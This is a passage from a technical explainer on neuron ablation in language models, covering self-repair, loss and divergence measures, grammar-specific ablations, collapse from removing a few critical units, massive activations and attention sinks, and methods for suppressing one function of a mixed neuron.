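λ is the dose defined earlier, γ is how strongly the later neuron depends on the signal, and "own" is what the neuron contributes when the signal is absent. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the neuron lowers the correct answer's score by 0.5 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 at a dose of zero. If a neuron switched on only after damage, plotting its contribution against dose would show a step instead of a line. Of the 81 neurons, 52 had a clearly negative γ and 16 had a clearly positive one. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. In these tests, rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two groups ablated different components and measured different things. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and one position in the prompt,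 so it is too early to say that all self-repair works this way.

If ablating a neuron has little effect, the researcher can calculate the neuron's direct effect and check whether the two differ. They can also hold later layers at their normal values during the ablation, which shows what the neuron contributes when those layers can't respond to its absence.

### Loss, perplexity and divergence

Coherence is not a single quantity, and an ablation can harm one part of it while leaving another intact. The broadest measure is the average loss L, in nats per token. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.) Perplexity is e^L, so

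perplexity after / perplexity before = e^(L after − L before)

Doubling perplexity adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per token, to the loss, whatever the starting point. Percentage changes in loss are harder to compare because their effect on perplexity depends on the starting loss. The 2.9 percent rise that Tigges and colleagues reported would multiply perplexity by about 1.06 if the loss started at 2.0, and by about 1.09 if it started at 3.0.

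Loss depends on which token actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution p before the ablation with the distribution q after it:

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum covers every possible next token t. Suppose a model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the ablation changes this to 0.8 and 0.2. If the text continues with the first word, the loss falls by 0.47, and the ablation seems to have helped. The KL divergence is 0.22 either way, because the prediction has changed. It shows how much the neuron influenced the output, but not whether the influence was good.

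A model can break down completely after an ablation that raises perplexity only modestly. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed 126 units of Qwen3-8B that were strongly active on very different prompts. Their units are rows and columns of the weight matrices, including those for attention. Perplexity on web text rose from 15.74 to 19.53 (0.22 nats per token), but scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual reasoning all fell to zero. Guessing on the multiple-choice knowledge test would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. Perplexity can miss this because it is computed by predicting each token from correct preceding text, whereas a model that generates text has to continue from its own mistakes.

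Test scores can fail in the opposite way. *Steering at the Source* (2026) added vectors to the residual stream to change a model's persona. Scores on the same knowledge test barely changed even after the generated text had become incoherent, and perplexity was not a reliable sign of the incoherence either.

### Grammar and generated text

Accuracy on minimal pairs, such as those in BLiMP, is a more specific measure of grammar, but it depends only on which sentence in each pair the model gives a higher probability. If an ablation cuts the acceptable sentence's log-probability advantage from 4 nats to 0.5, accuracy stays the same. Reporting the average advantage along with accuracy would reveal this damage.

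Comparing surprisal by word class shows which kinds of words in ordinary text an ablation affects most. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, and is that token's contribution to the loss. Kong and colleagues labeled each token's part of speech, compared its surprisal under the target ablation and under the perplexity-matched one, and subtracted the average difference. The remainder shows which classes the target ablation harmed disproportionately. A class with a negative value may still have become harder to predict, but by less than average.

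For generated text, the researcher should use the same prompts before and after the ablation and always take the most probable next token, so that chance doesn't add differences. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) gives a simple measure of repetition. For sequences of two, three and four tokens, it divides the number of different sequences by the total number, then multiplies the three results. In "the court the court the court the court", with one token per word, this gives

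2/7 × 2/6 × 2/5 = 0.04

A text that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 1. The same source also measures coherence as the text's average log-probability under a second language model. Text that loops is easy to predict and may score well on the second measure, so that measure can't replace the first.

Assessing whether a text is well formed and stays on topic usually requires a judge. In *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated coherence from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore factual errors. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed scheme adapted from tests for people with brain damage. They zeroed parts of the weight matrices of small models, and another model checked the output for 21 symptoms, including repetition loops, unclear meaning, shortened sentences and drifting off topic. Scoring each symptom separately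 is more useful here than giving a single rating, because ablating a punctuation neuron should cause different symptoms from ablating a subject-matter neuron.

A judge may also react to harmless changes in wording. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) tests coherence measures on paraphrases and on text deliberately damaged with contradictions, broken transitions, shuffled words or repeated sentences. A good measure should penalize the damaged text more than the paraphrases.

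### An ablation plan for the law neuron

Per unit of activation, the invented law neuron adds 0.2 to the logit of "court" and 0.1 to the logit of "however". Someone who believes it is purely a law neuron might zero it and check perplexity. To calculate the result, suppose that "court" follows 20 percent of legal terms, that "however" follows 10 percent of semicolons, and that the intact model predicts both at these rates. Suppose also that "court" almost never follows a semicolon, that "however" almost never follows a legal term, and that nothing in the model compensates for zeroing the neuron.

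| Predictions scored | Number per 10,000 | Total change in loss (nats) | Average change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 10,000 | +2.71 | +0.0003 |
| After legal terms | 100 | +2.54 | +0.025 |
| After semicolons closing a legal clause | 10 | +0.10 | +0.010 |
| After other semicolons | 40 | +0.07 | +0.002 |
| After other semicolons, next token "however" | 4 | +0.71 | +0.18 |
| After other semicolons, any other next token | 36 | −0.64 | −0.02 |

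Over all tokens, a perplexity of 20 would rise to about 20.005, and nearly all of the increase would come from legal terms. Even an average over semicolons outside legal text barely changes. There, the ablation lowers the probability of "however" from 0.10 to 0.084, which makes predictions worse when "however" comes next but slightly better when something else does, and the two effects almost cancel out. The damage is visible only in the row for semicolons followed by "however".

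A better plan is to use the neuron's output vector to predict the effect before ablating anything. In this case, the model should get worse at predicting "however" after semicolons. To test this, the researcher collects several hundred new passages in which "however" follows a semicolon, about half of them legal, and similar passages in which it follows a period. They then zero the neuron at every token and record the surprisal of "however" in each group. Surprisal should rise after semicolons in both legal and non-legal text, with a larger rise in legal text, but not after periods outside legal text, where the neuron is inactive. Zeroing the neuron only at the semicolon should give almost the same result if the effect starts there.

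As controls, the researcher ablates other neurons from the same layer, one at a time, chosen for similar activations on semicolons and output vectors of similar length. If ablating these raises the surprisal of "however" just as much, the effect isn't specific to the original neuron. Also matching the controls by their effect on overall perplexity would add little for one neuron, because that effect is so small, but it becomes necessary if the researcher ablates a group of similar neurons.

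The last step is to check for self-repair. After a semicolon in a recipe, the neuron's direct effect on the logit for "however" is about 0.2, so ablating the neuron should lower the logit by that much. If the logit falls by only 0.05, the rest of the model has compensated for three-quarters of the loss, and the change in output underestimates the neuron's contribution.

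## What ablation does to grammar and to coherent output

Ablating a single neuron rarely changes a model's output enough to measure, so researchers who study grammar usually ablate about 1 percent of the neurons at once. Some of these groups matter much more for grammar than for other abilities. But removing a few particular components can turn everything a model writes into nonsense, and a researcher who tests only grammar could mistake this for damage specific to grammar.

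### Neurons with unusual distributions

Kong and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments. They chose neurons by the shape of the distribution of their pre-activations (gate values, in gated models) rather than by their response to grammar, so the selection could not produce a grammatical result. They ran each model on Wikipedia text, recorded these values for each neuron, and rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between the rescaled values and a bell curve, which is roughly the average distance the values would have to move to form one. The distance is 0 for a neuron whose values already form a bell curve, and about 0.54 for one whose rescaled values are −1 half the time and 1 the other half. The researchers selected the 1 percent of neurons in each layer with the largest distances and called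 them Wasserstein neurons.

These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they make up 80 to 91 percent of the top 1 percent of neurons when the researchers rank neurons directly by how well they separate similar inputs. One neuron in the second layer of Pythia 1.4B separates "for" from "the", whose input vectors are fairly similar. Another in the same layer separates punctuation from other tokens, and a third picks out "and".

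The first of these neurons distinguishes tokens mainly by how negative their pre-activations are. In eight of the ten pairs of tokens that it separated most widely, both pre-activations were negative. GELU preserves part of such a difference, turning −0.5 into −0.15 but −3 into −0.004.

To test whether models use this, the researchers set only the negative gate values of the Wasserstein neurons to zero. They measured grammar with BLiMP and with Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), a set of about 350,000 minimal pairs covering subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context. They also ran eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. For comparison, they made the same change to a random 1 percent of neurons and to the much larger perplexity-matched set described earlier. The table gives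 accuracy in percent. The last row for each model is the average over the eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Test | Intact | Wasserstein neurons | Perplexity-matched set | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
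| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | Eight other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | Eight other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

Ablating the Wasserstein neurons in Llama and Mistral reduced accuracy on TSE to about 55 percent, where guessing would score 50. The perplexity-matched ablation slightly improved it. On the other tests, the matched ablation did more damage. In Llama, it raised the error rate by about 11 points, compared with about 4 for the Wasserstein neurons. Researchers call this a double dissociation, meaning that each ablation does more harm to a different ability. It rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that one ablation was just more damaging overall.

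Qwen3 doesn't show a double dissociation. The Wasserstein ablation harmed its grammar more than the matched ablation did, but on average it also harmed the other abilities slightly more. Each ablation did more harm than the other on four of the eight non-grammar tests.

In Llama, the Wasserstein ablation also made determiners such as "the", auxiliaries such as "has", particles and punctuation disproportionately hard to predict compared with the matched ablation. It had no such effect on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

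Ablating Wasserstein neurons damaged some kinds of grammar more than others. Accuracy on BLiMP, which covers many more rules than TSE, fell by only 3.7 points in Llama. Within BLiMP, accuracy fell most on ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies) and subject-verb agreement. Early layers mattered most. Ablating these neurons in only the first four layers raised the error rate on words like "ever" by 20 points.

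The training history is consistent with Wasserstein neurons playing a causal role in grammar. In the Pythia models, these neurons became distinguishable within the first 50 billion tokens of training. As their distributions became more unusual, ablating them harmed grammar more, while the two control ablations showed little or no such trend.

Two weaknesses remain. First, the matched set contained 20 to 50 times as many neurons as the Wasserstein set, so the comparison is partly between concentrated and widely spread damage. A better control would be another small group of neurons with an equally large effect on perplexity. Second, the eight other tests only require the model to choose among given answers, which it can do without producing a single determiner.

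The experiment also doesn't show what these neurons' positive values do. Setting those to zero raised perplexity even more than removing the negative ones, but the researchers did not report the effect on grammar. A Wasserstein neuron could respond to a topic when its gate value is positive and separate function words when it is negative. That would make it a mixed neuron, but a list of its strongest activations would not reveal this. Reversing the sign of the small negative outputs in the top 2 percent of neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. At that level the model has lost almost all of its abilities, so the result reveals little about grammar in particular.

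### Units for 67 points of grammar

Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units by their response to grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, they picked the 1 percent of units whose activation at the last token differed most in size between correct and incorrect sentences. The selection was reliable, because when they repeated it separately on two halves of the sentences, the two sets shared 63 to 95 percent of their units, depending on the contrast, compared with 1 percent for random sets.

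The average drop of 7.6 points from setting these units to zero conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon3 3B | 5.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.76 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is only 3.9 points. In DeepSeek, removing a unit that responded reliably to a grammatical error could make almost no difference to the model's judgment. A reliable response is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on the unit.

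The units for different kinds of agreement overlapped. A typical pair of contrasts about subject-verb agreement shared 40 percent of their units. Pairs from two different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, shared 15 to 23 percent, while agreement contrasts shared only 6 to 8 percent with contrasts about the rest of grammar. The pattern also appeared in Russian and Chinese. The researchers found no general "grammar units", since no unit belonged to the sets for all 67 contrasts. One unit in Gemma, however, belonged to 52 of the sets.

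They also checked whether the agreement units respond only to syntax by replacing a noun or verb in correct sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units most sensitive to these changes made up 13 percent of the agreement units. The researchers stress that this is less than the overlap between kinds of agreement. But it is about twice the overlap between agreement and other grammar, so many of these units seem to respond to changes of word or meaning as well.

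These units are coordinates of the residual stream, so the results apply to neurons only indirectly. Each coordinate sums contributions from every neuron and attention layer before it. In a model such as Llama 3 8B, 14,336 neurons per layer write to the same coordinate. Setting the coordinate to zero removes only a small part of each neuron's contribution. Two kinds of agreement could therefore share a coordinate even if different neurons handle them.

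The researchers then searched the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. Units for agreement came mainly from MLP outputs, and units for several long-distance relations came mainly from attention. This makes it more likely that neurons contribute to agreement, but each coordinate of an MLP block's output is a sum over all the neurons in the block. Identifying which neurons matter would require repeating the selection on the hidden neurons.

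### Neurons that affect the category of the next word

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) ablated individual hidden neurons in Llama 3 8B, selected for helping to predict whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They started with incomplete sentences from the British National Corpus. To make sure the next word's category was predictable, they had GPT-4o-mini write ten continuations of each sentence and kept the sentence only if all ten matched the category in the original text.

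They then estimated each neuron's contribution by raising its value from zero to its normal level in ten steps and adding up the effects on the prediction. For each category, they kept the neurons in each layer that most often ranked among the top contributors, provided a statistical test showed a preference among the four categories. This left 5,228 of 458,752 neurons, or 1.1 percent.

A simple classifier could identify the category of the next word from which of these neurons contributed strongly. It was right 91 percent of the time using only the 97 selected neurons in the last layer, and an average of 73 percent of the time for the first five layers.

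The researchers next disabled all the selected neurons and counted how often the model's predicted word changed category. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

| Expected next word | Changed category, selected neurons | Changed category, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
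| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

A continuation can change category and still be grammatical. After "The judge was", the model could grammatically continue with "angry", "dismissing" or "a". The filtering makes such cases less common, because the expected category was the only one that appeared in ten attempts, but it doesn't rule them out. The study did not count how many of the changed continuations were ungrammatical.

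The random control is also weak here, because Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose neurons partly for their large effects on predictions. They did not match the chosen and random sets by perplexity, test other abilities, or disable the neurons for one category at a time to check whether predictions for the others stayed intact. The differences between categories could even come from general damage. For instance, predictions changed category least often where a noun was expected, which would also happen if a damaged model tends to predict nouns.

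### Neurons for who did what

Some grammatical relations are closely tied to meaning. In "The dog chased the cat", the dog is the agent, the one who performs the action, and it is still the agent in "The cat was chased by the dog". Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested neurons that respond to such roles in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. Their models had to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence, and F1 measured how well those words matched the correct answer.

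In each layer, the researchers looked for patterns of neuron activity that differed between roles and selected up to 20 neurons that contributed most to them. In four small models they had trained themselves, they removed the "agent" neurons, trained the model further on the questions, and measured F1 on questions about agents. In existing GPT-2 and Pythia models, they removed the neurons without further training.

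| Model | Parameters | Change in agent F1 (points) | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the researchers | 0.4 million | −2.9 | not reported |
| Trained by the researchers | 3.2 million | −1.9 | not reported |
| Trained by the researchers | 18.9 million | +1.9 | not reported |
| Trained by the researchers | 56.7 million | +14.4 | not reported |
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | −9.4 | +0.1 |
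| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The 14.4-point improvement is the most surprising result, but also the least reliable. It comes from a single training run of a tiny model, in which agent F1 rose from 9.6 to 24.0. Before ablation, that model scored only 5.4 on the test questions overall, although it had reached 65.8 on the full set in the main experiment. The further training also gave it a chance to learn the task another way. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that the neurons had begun to interfere with the task, but one run at such low accuracy can't establish that.

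In GPT-2 and Pythia, where results were averaged over five runs, ablation never clearly helped, and the harm shrank toward zero as the models grew. Larger models may spread information about agents over more neurons, so removing a fixed number matters less. Some neurons could also compensate for the loss of others. Either way, an ablation that has a clear effect in a small model may have no measurable effect in a larger one that represents agents just as well.

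The trend doesn't hold for every role. Removing neurons that respond to expressions of time, such as "yesterday", lowered F1 on questions about time by 0.5 points in GPT-2 Small but by 3.9 in GPT-2 Medium.

### When removing a few units destroys the output

All the ablations above covered dozens or thousands of units and did limited damage. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found much smaller sets that destroy a model's ability to produce language. They added random noise to a model's input, ranked its units by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked units to zero one at a time until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 units.

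| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 10.9 | 1.48 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is 128,256 for Llama 3 8B. After ablation, Llama's perplexity was more than ten times higher than that, so it was giving high probabilities to wrong tokens. In three models with 70 billion parameters or more, ablation reduced scores to exactly zero on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming, mathematics and following instructions.

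The collapse came suddenly, when the last critical unit was removed. When asked for the capital of France, one of the 70-billion-parameter models gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 after losing one critical unit, 0.46 after two, and 0.000005 after all three. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has four critical units, removing any three raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Removing them together raised the loss by 11.4 nats per token, compared with a total of 0.09 for removing each one separately, so ablating one unit at a time would make all four seem unimportant.

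Qin and colleagues call these units neurons, but most of them are coordinates of an MLP block's output. Setting one to zero stops the block from adding anything to one coordinate of the residual stream, whichever neurons the contribution came from. Setting gate or up values to zero does silence individual neurons, and it did much less damage. Silencing the ten most sensitive neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3-billion-parameter version. The fourfold rise in the smaller model is still enough to distort any test of grammar.

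### The part that the first token and punctuation play

Such a collapse most likely happens because models depend on massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, at a few tokens, that are often a thousand or more times larger than usual. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks add these values, which then stay in the residual stream through most of the model until late blocks subtract them. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP block of layer 7 adds them, and those of layers 35 and 36 cancel them.

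The huge values can come from a few gated neurons with an unusual arrangement of weights. In these neurons, w_gate and w_up point in almost the same direction, and the gate is so far open that SiLU barely changes the gate value. If the two lists of weights were identical, the activation would be about

(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x) = (w · x)²

Doubling the match between the input and w would then make the activation four times as large. The output vector of each of these neurons also has an exceptionally large entry, so an input that closely matches w produces a very large value in that coordinate.

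Massive activations occur mostly on the first token of a text, periods and newlines, and hardly depend on meaning. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention always transforms it in the same way, which pushes it toward the direction that triggers the neurons. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, whatever comes before them, so they are transformed in nearly the same way.

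Later layers never use the huge values directly, because each block first rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. The table shows how setting the two large coordinates to zero changes the next block's input.

| Large coordinates left | Size of each after rescaling | Size of each ordinary coordinate after rescaling |
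|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 63.9 | 0.06 |
| 0 | none | 1.00 |

As long as a large coordinate remains, it makes up almost all of the block's input, so later layers receive nearly identical inputs for very different tokens. When the last large coordinate disappears, the ordinary ones become 16 times larger, and the later layers receive an input unlike any in training. This could explain why removing three of four critical units does little harm and removing the fourth is disastrous. Qin and colleagues argue that their units are not just outliers of scale, since the results were the same at different levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not massive activations.

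The near-identical vectors are useful to attention. A token's attention weights over itself and earlier tokens always add up to one, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) therefore direct the excess to the first token or a period, and researchers call a token used this way an attention sink. If the sink disappears, that attention has to go to other tokens, and each of these heads then adds information to the residual stream that it would normally leave out.

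Experiments on trained models support parts of this account. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing what the first MLP block of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token prevented both the massive activations and the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that completely removing sinks always made models perform worse, while moderately weakening them improved performance. The trigger may differ between models. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single coordinate of the MLP block's input determines whether a token develops massive activations, and an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models.

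A model doesn't need massive activations to learn language. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different rescaling steps. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1, with a largest activation of 3,818. Two other designs reached 10.0 while keeping the largest activation below 160. So the collapse after an ablation shows only how much a trained model relies on these values.

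### Single critical weights

Removing a single weight among billions can severely harm a model. Earlier work by Yu and colleagues identified such weights in W_down and called them "super weights". The exceptionally large entries that Sun and colleagues describe in neurons' output vectors are weights of this kind. Setting one to zero leaves the neuron's activation unchanged but stops the neuron from writing to the coordinate that matters.

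Not every model has a weight that can be found this way. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the experiment on ten models. It confirmed that super weights are critical in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, but removing the largest weights of Gemma 2 9B did no harm. Size alone does not reliably predict whether a weight is critical. The largest weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B are bigger than those of the smaller OLMo model (1.20 against 0.83), but they are not critical in the same way. A weight's importance depends on whether it helps produce the unusual activations that a particular model relies on.

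Massive activations may also have affected some of the grammar results. Suppose one large coordinate persists through 25 layers, and a researcher sets a random 1 percent of coordinates to zero in each layer. The chance of hitting the large one in at least one layer is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22 percent. With 5 percent of coordinates, it is 72 percent. This might partly explain why random ablation did so much damage in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' 5 percent test.

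### Telling collapse from a loss of grammar

When a model loses only one grammatical function, its output stays readable but contains a particular kind of error. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) produced such an error by changing SAE features instead of neurons. After a phrase such as "the men in the park", Pythia-70M normally continues with a plural verb such as "are". When they removed the "plural" features from the subject noun, the model produced singular verbs such as "is". Changing the "singular" features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results.

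*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes a general collapse in two models that answer questions about images. As the researchers removed more units from LLaVA-1.5 7B, its descriptions at first matched the images less well while perplexity stayed the same. Then perplexity rose at least a thousandfold, and the models produced strings such as "and, and" or a single repeated letter. By that point the model had also lost its vocabulary and subject matter, so a string of conjunctions doesn't show that only syntax failed.

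| What to check | Loss of a grammatical function | General collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Readable, with one kind of error | Repetition or nonsense |
| Other abilities | Mostly intact | Near zero or at chance |
| Surprisal by word class | Rises mainly for certain classes | Rises for nearly all words |
| Attention to the first token | Little change | Often a sharp drop |

By these standards, ablating the Wasserstein neurons in Llama and Mistral specifically impaired grammar. Accuracy on agreement fell almost to chance, but the models kept most of their other abilities. For the neurons that changed the category of the next word, nobody has published the comparisons needed to tell whether ablation impairs grammar specifically or disrupts output in general. Ji and colleagues' ablation of Qwen3 8B showed that perplexity alone would not be enough to tell.

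The effects of ablating neurons that respond to punctuation are easy to misread. Suppose a neuron fires on periods, newlines and the first token of every text, and ablating it makes the output incoherent. The neuron may detect sentence boundaries that the model needs to know, or it may be one of those that create massive activations. To find out, a researcher can ablate it everywhere except at periods, newlines and the first token, and then only at those tokens. If the second ablation causes nearly all the damage, the next step is to check whether it also removes the large coordinates and the attention sinks.

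Partial damage to the sinks is harder to recognize. Sun and colleagues found that sinks help some attention heads concentrate on nearby words, which carry much of a sentence's local structure. Weakening a sink could therefore harm agreement between neighboring words before the text becomes visibly incoherent. On a grammar test, this would look just like the loss of a grammatical neuron.

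## Separating the functions of a mixed neuron

Zeroing a mixed neuron removes all of its functions, as in the invented example of the law neuron. To remove or study only one function, researchers have to distinguish the neuron's activations by their strength, by what other neurons do at the same token, or by the prediction they affect. Alternatively, they can train a new model whose neurons are less mixed.

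### Suppressing one range of activations

If a neuron responds to two concepts with different strengths, a researcher could suppress only the activations typical of one of them. Haider and colleagues tested this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* with texts labeled by news topic, emotion or encyclopedia category. They recorded each unit's activation at the last token, where the model was about to give the label, and calculated the average μ and standard deviation σ for each concept. They defined the concept's range as

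[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

which covers about 98.8 percent of a bell curve. To remove a concept, they set a unit to zero whenever its activation fell inside the range, and otherwise left it alone.

This works best if the activations for different concepts form bell curves that hardly overlap. The curves were roughly bell-shaped, but the overlap varied greatly between models. When the labels were encyclopedia categories, the overlap was less than a quarter in 86 percent of comparisons for BERT, but in only 27 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. When the labels were emotions, Llama's overlap was less than a quarter in 4 percent of comparisons and more than three quarters in 42 percent.

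These units are coordinates of the residual stream. Each one sums many contributions, so its values tend to form a bell curve. A single neuron is often close to zero on most tokens, so its activations may be distributed quite differently. Kong and colleagues found that the neurons whose values deviate most from a bell curve are especially important for grammar.

The table compares range suppression in Llama with zeroing the same units completely. The researchers chose the 30 percent of units most active for the target concept. Drops in accuracy are in percentage points, and the intact model's perplexity was 7.0.

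| Labels | What the researchers zeroed | Drop for the target concept | Average drop for the others | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Whole units | 93.4 | 66.0 | 12.8 |
| | One range | 93.5 | 48.4 | 8.0 |
| Emotions | Whole units | 79.5 | 69.6 | 11.6 |
| | One range | 79.7 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| Encyclopedia categories | Whole units | 99.2 | 91.2 | 12.2 |
| | One range | 98.6 | 66.3 | 7.9 |

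Zeroing one range removed the target concept as thoroughly as zeroing whole units and raised perplexity much less, but the other concepts still lost about half their accuracy or more. The method worked better in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the task, where removing an encyclopedia category by zeroing whole units lowered scores for the other categories by 15.4 points, compared with 1.5 points when zeroing ranges.

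Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from changing fewer activations, since values outside the range stay the same. A useful control would be to zero an equal share of activations in ranges unrelated to the concept.

A gentler version weakens activations instead of zeroing them. An activation x inside the range becomes

0.5 × |x − μ| / (2.5σ) × x

so a value at the concept's average drops to zero, and a value at the edge of the range drops by half. In Llama, this raised perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6 and cost the other encyclopedia categories 11 to 31 points. It was also less reliable at removing the target, and two of the 14 categories lost less than 25 points.

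### Suppressing by probability

An activation inside one concept's range may be just as typical of another concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, deal with this by suppressing each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. Let f_i(x) be how common the activation x is in texts about concept i. If all concepts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that x came from concept i is

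π_i(x) = f_i(x) / Σ_m f_m(x)

where the sum covers all the labeled concepts. Within the target's range, the method replaces x with

(1 − π_i(x)) x

and it leaves values outside the range unchanged. An activation that only the target produces therefore drops to zero, while one equally common under two concepts drops by half.

The researchers tested the method on coordinates of the last layer's residual stream in Gemma 2 2B. Here are the results for three of their five tasks, with drops again given in points.

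| Labels | Method | Drop for the target | Average drop for the others | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Zero whole units | 71.0 | 59.4 | 22.9 |
| | Zero one range | 69.9 | 54.7 | 2.3 |
| | Suppress by probability | 27.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| News topics | Zero whole units | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.9 |
| | Zero one range | 27.6 | 19.4 | 1.0 |
| | Suppress by probability | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
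| Encyclopedia categories | Zero whole units | 36.4 | 19.4 | 10.9 |
| | Zero one range | 35.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 |
| | Suppress by probability | 12.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Suppressing by probability did the least damage to other concepts and to the model's overall predictions. But on four of the five tasks, it removed much less of the target concept than zeroing whole units did. Fereidouni and colleagues rank methods mainly by the target's drop minus the average drop for other concepts, which can favor a method that has little effect on either. Someone who needs to remove a concept would have to look at the target's drop alone.

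The assumption that all concepts are equally likely suits a labeled dataset better than ordinary text. Suppose an activation is four times as common in legal text as in other text. The method calculates an 80 percent probability that the token is legal and removes 80 percent of the activation. If only 1.1 percent of tokens are legal, the actual probability is about 4 percent, so nearly all the activations it weakens this way occur on tokens that aren't legal text.

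### Whether law and punctuation fall in different ranges

A topic and a punctuation mark need not activate a neuron with different strengths. The strength depends on how closely the neuron's input weights match each feature. The two features can also occur together, as when a legal text contains a semicolon, whereas labels such as "sports" and "business" are alternatives. A neuron that adds its inputs therefore has a third typical activation when both features are present.

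The invented law neuron shows what can go wrong. Its activation averages 3.18 over all 110 legal tokens in the sample, with a standard deviation of 0.57, so the range for law is 1.74 to 4.62. The table shows what happens when a researcher tries to remove law with each method, treating "legal" and "not legal" as the two concepts.

| Token | Normal activation | Wanted | Zeroing the range | Suppressing by probability |
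|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semicolon outside legal text | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Semicolon closing a legal clause | 5.00 | about 2 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Zeroing the range turns the neuron off on semicolons in recipes but leaves it fully active on semicolons in contracts. Suppressing by probability leaves the neuron active in recipes, because none of the legal tokens produces an activation of 1.95, but it also fails to suppress the neuron in contracts.

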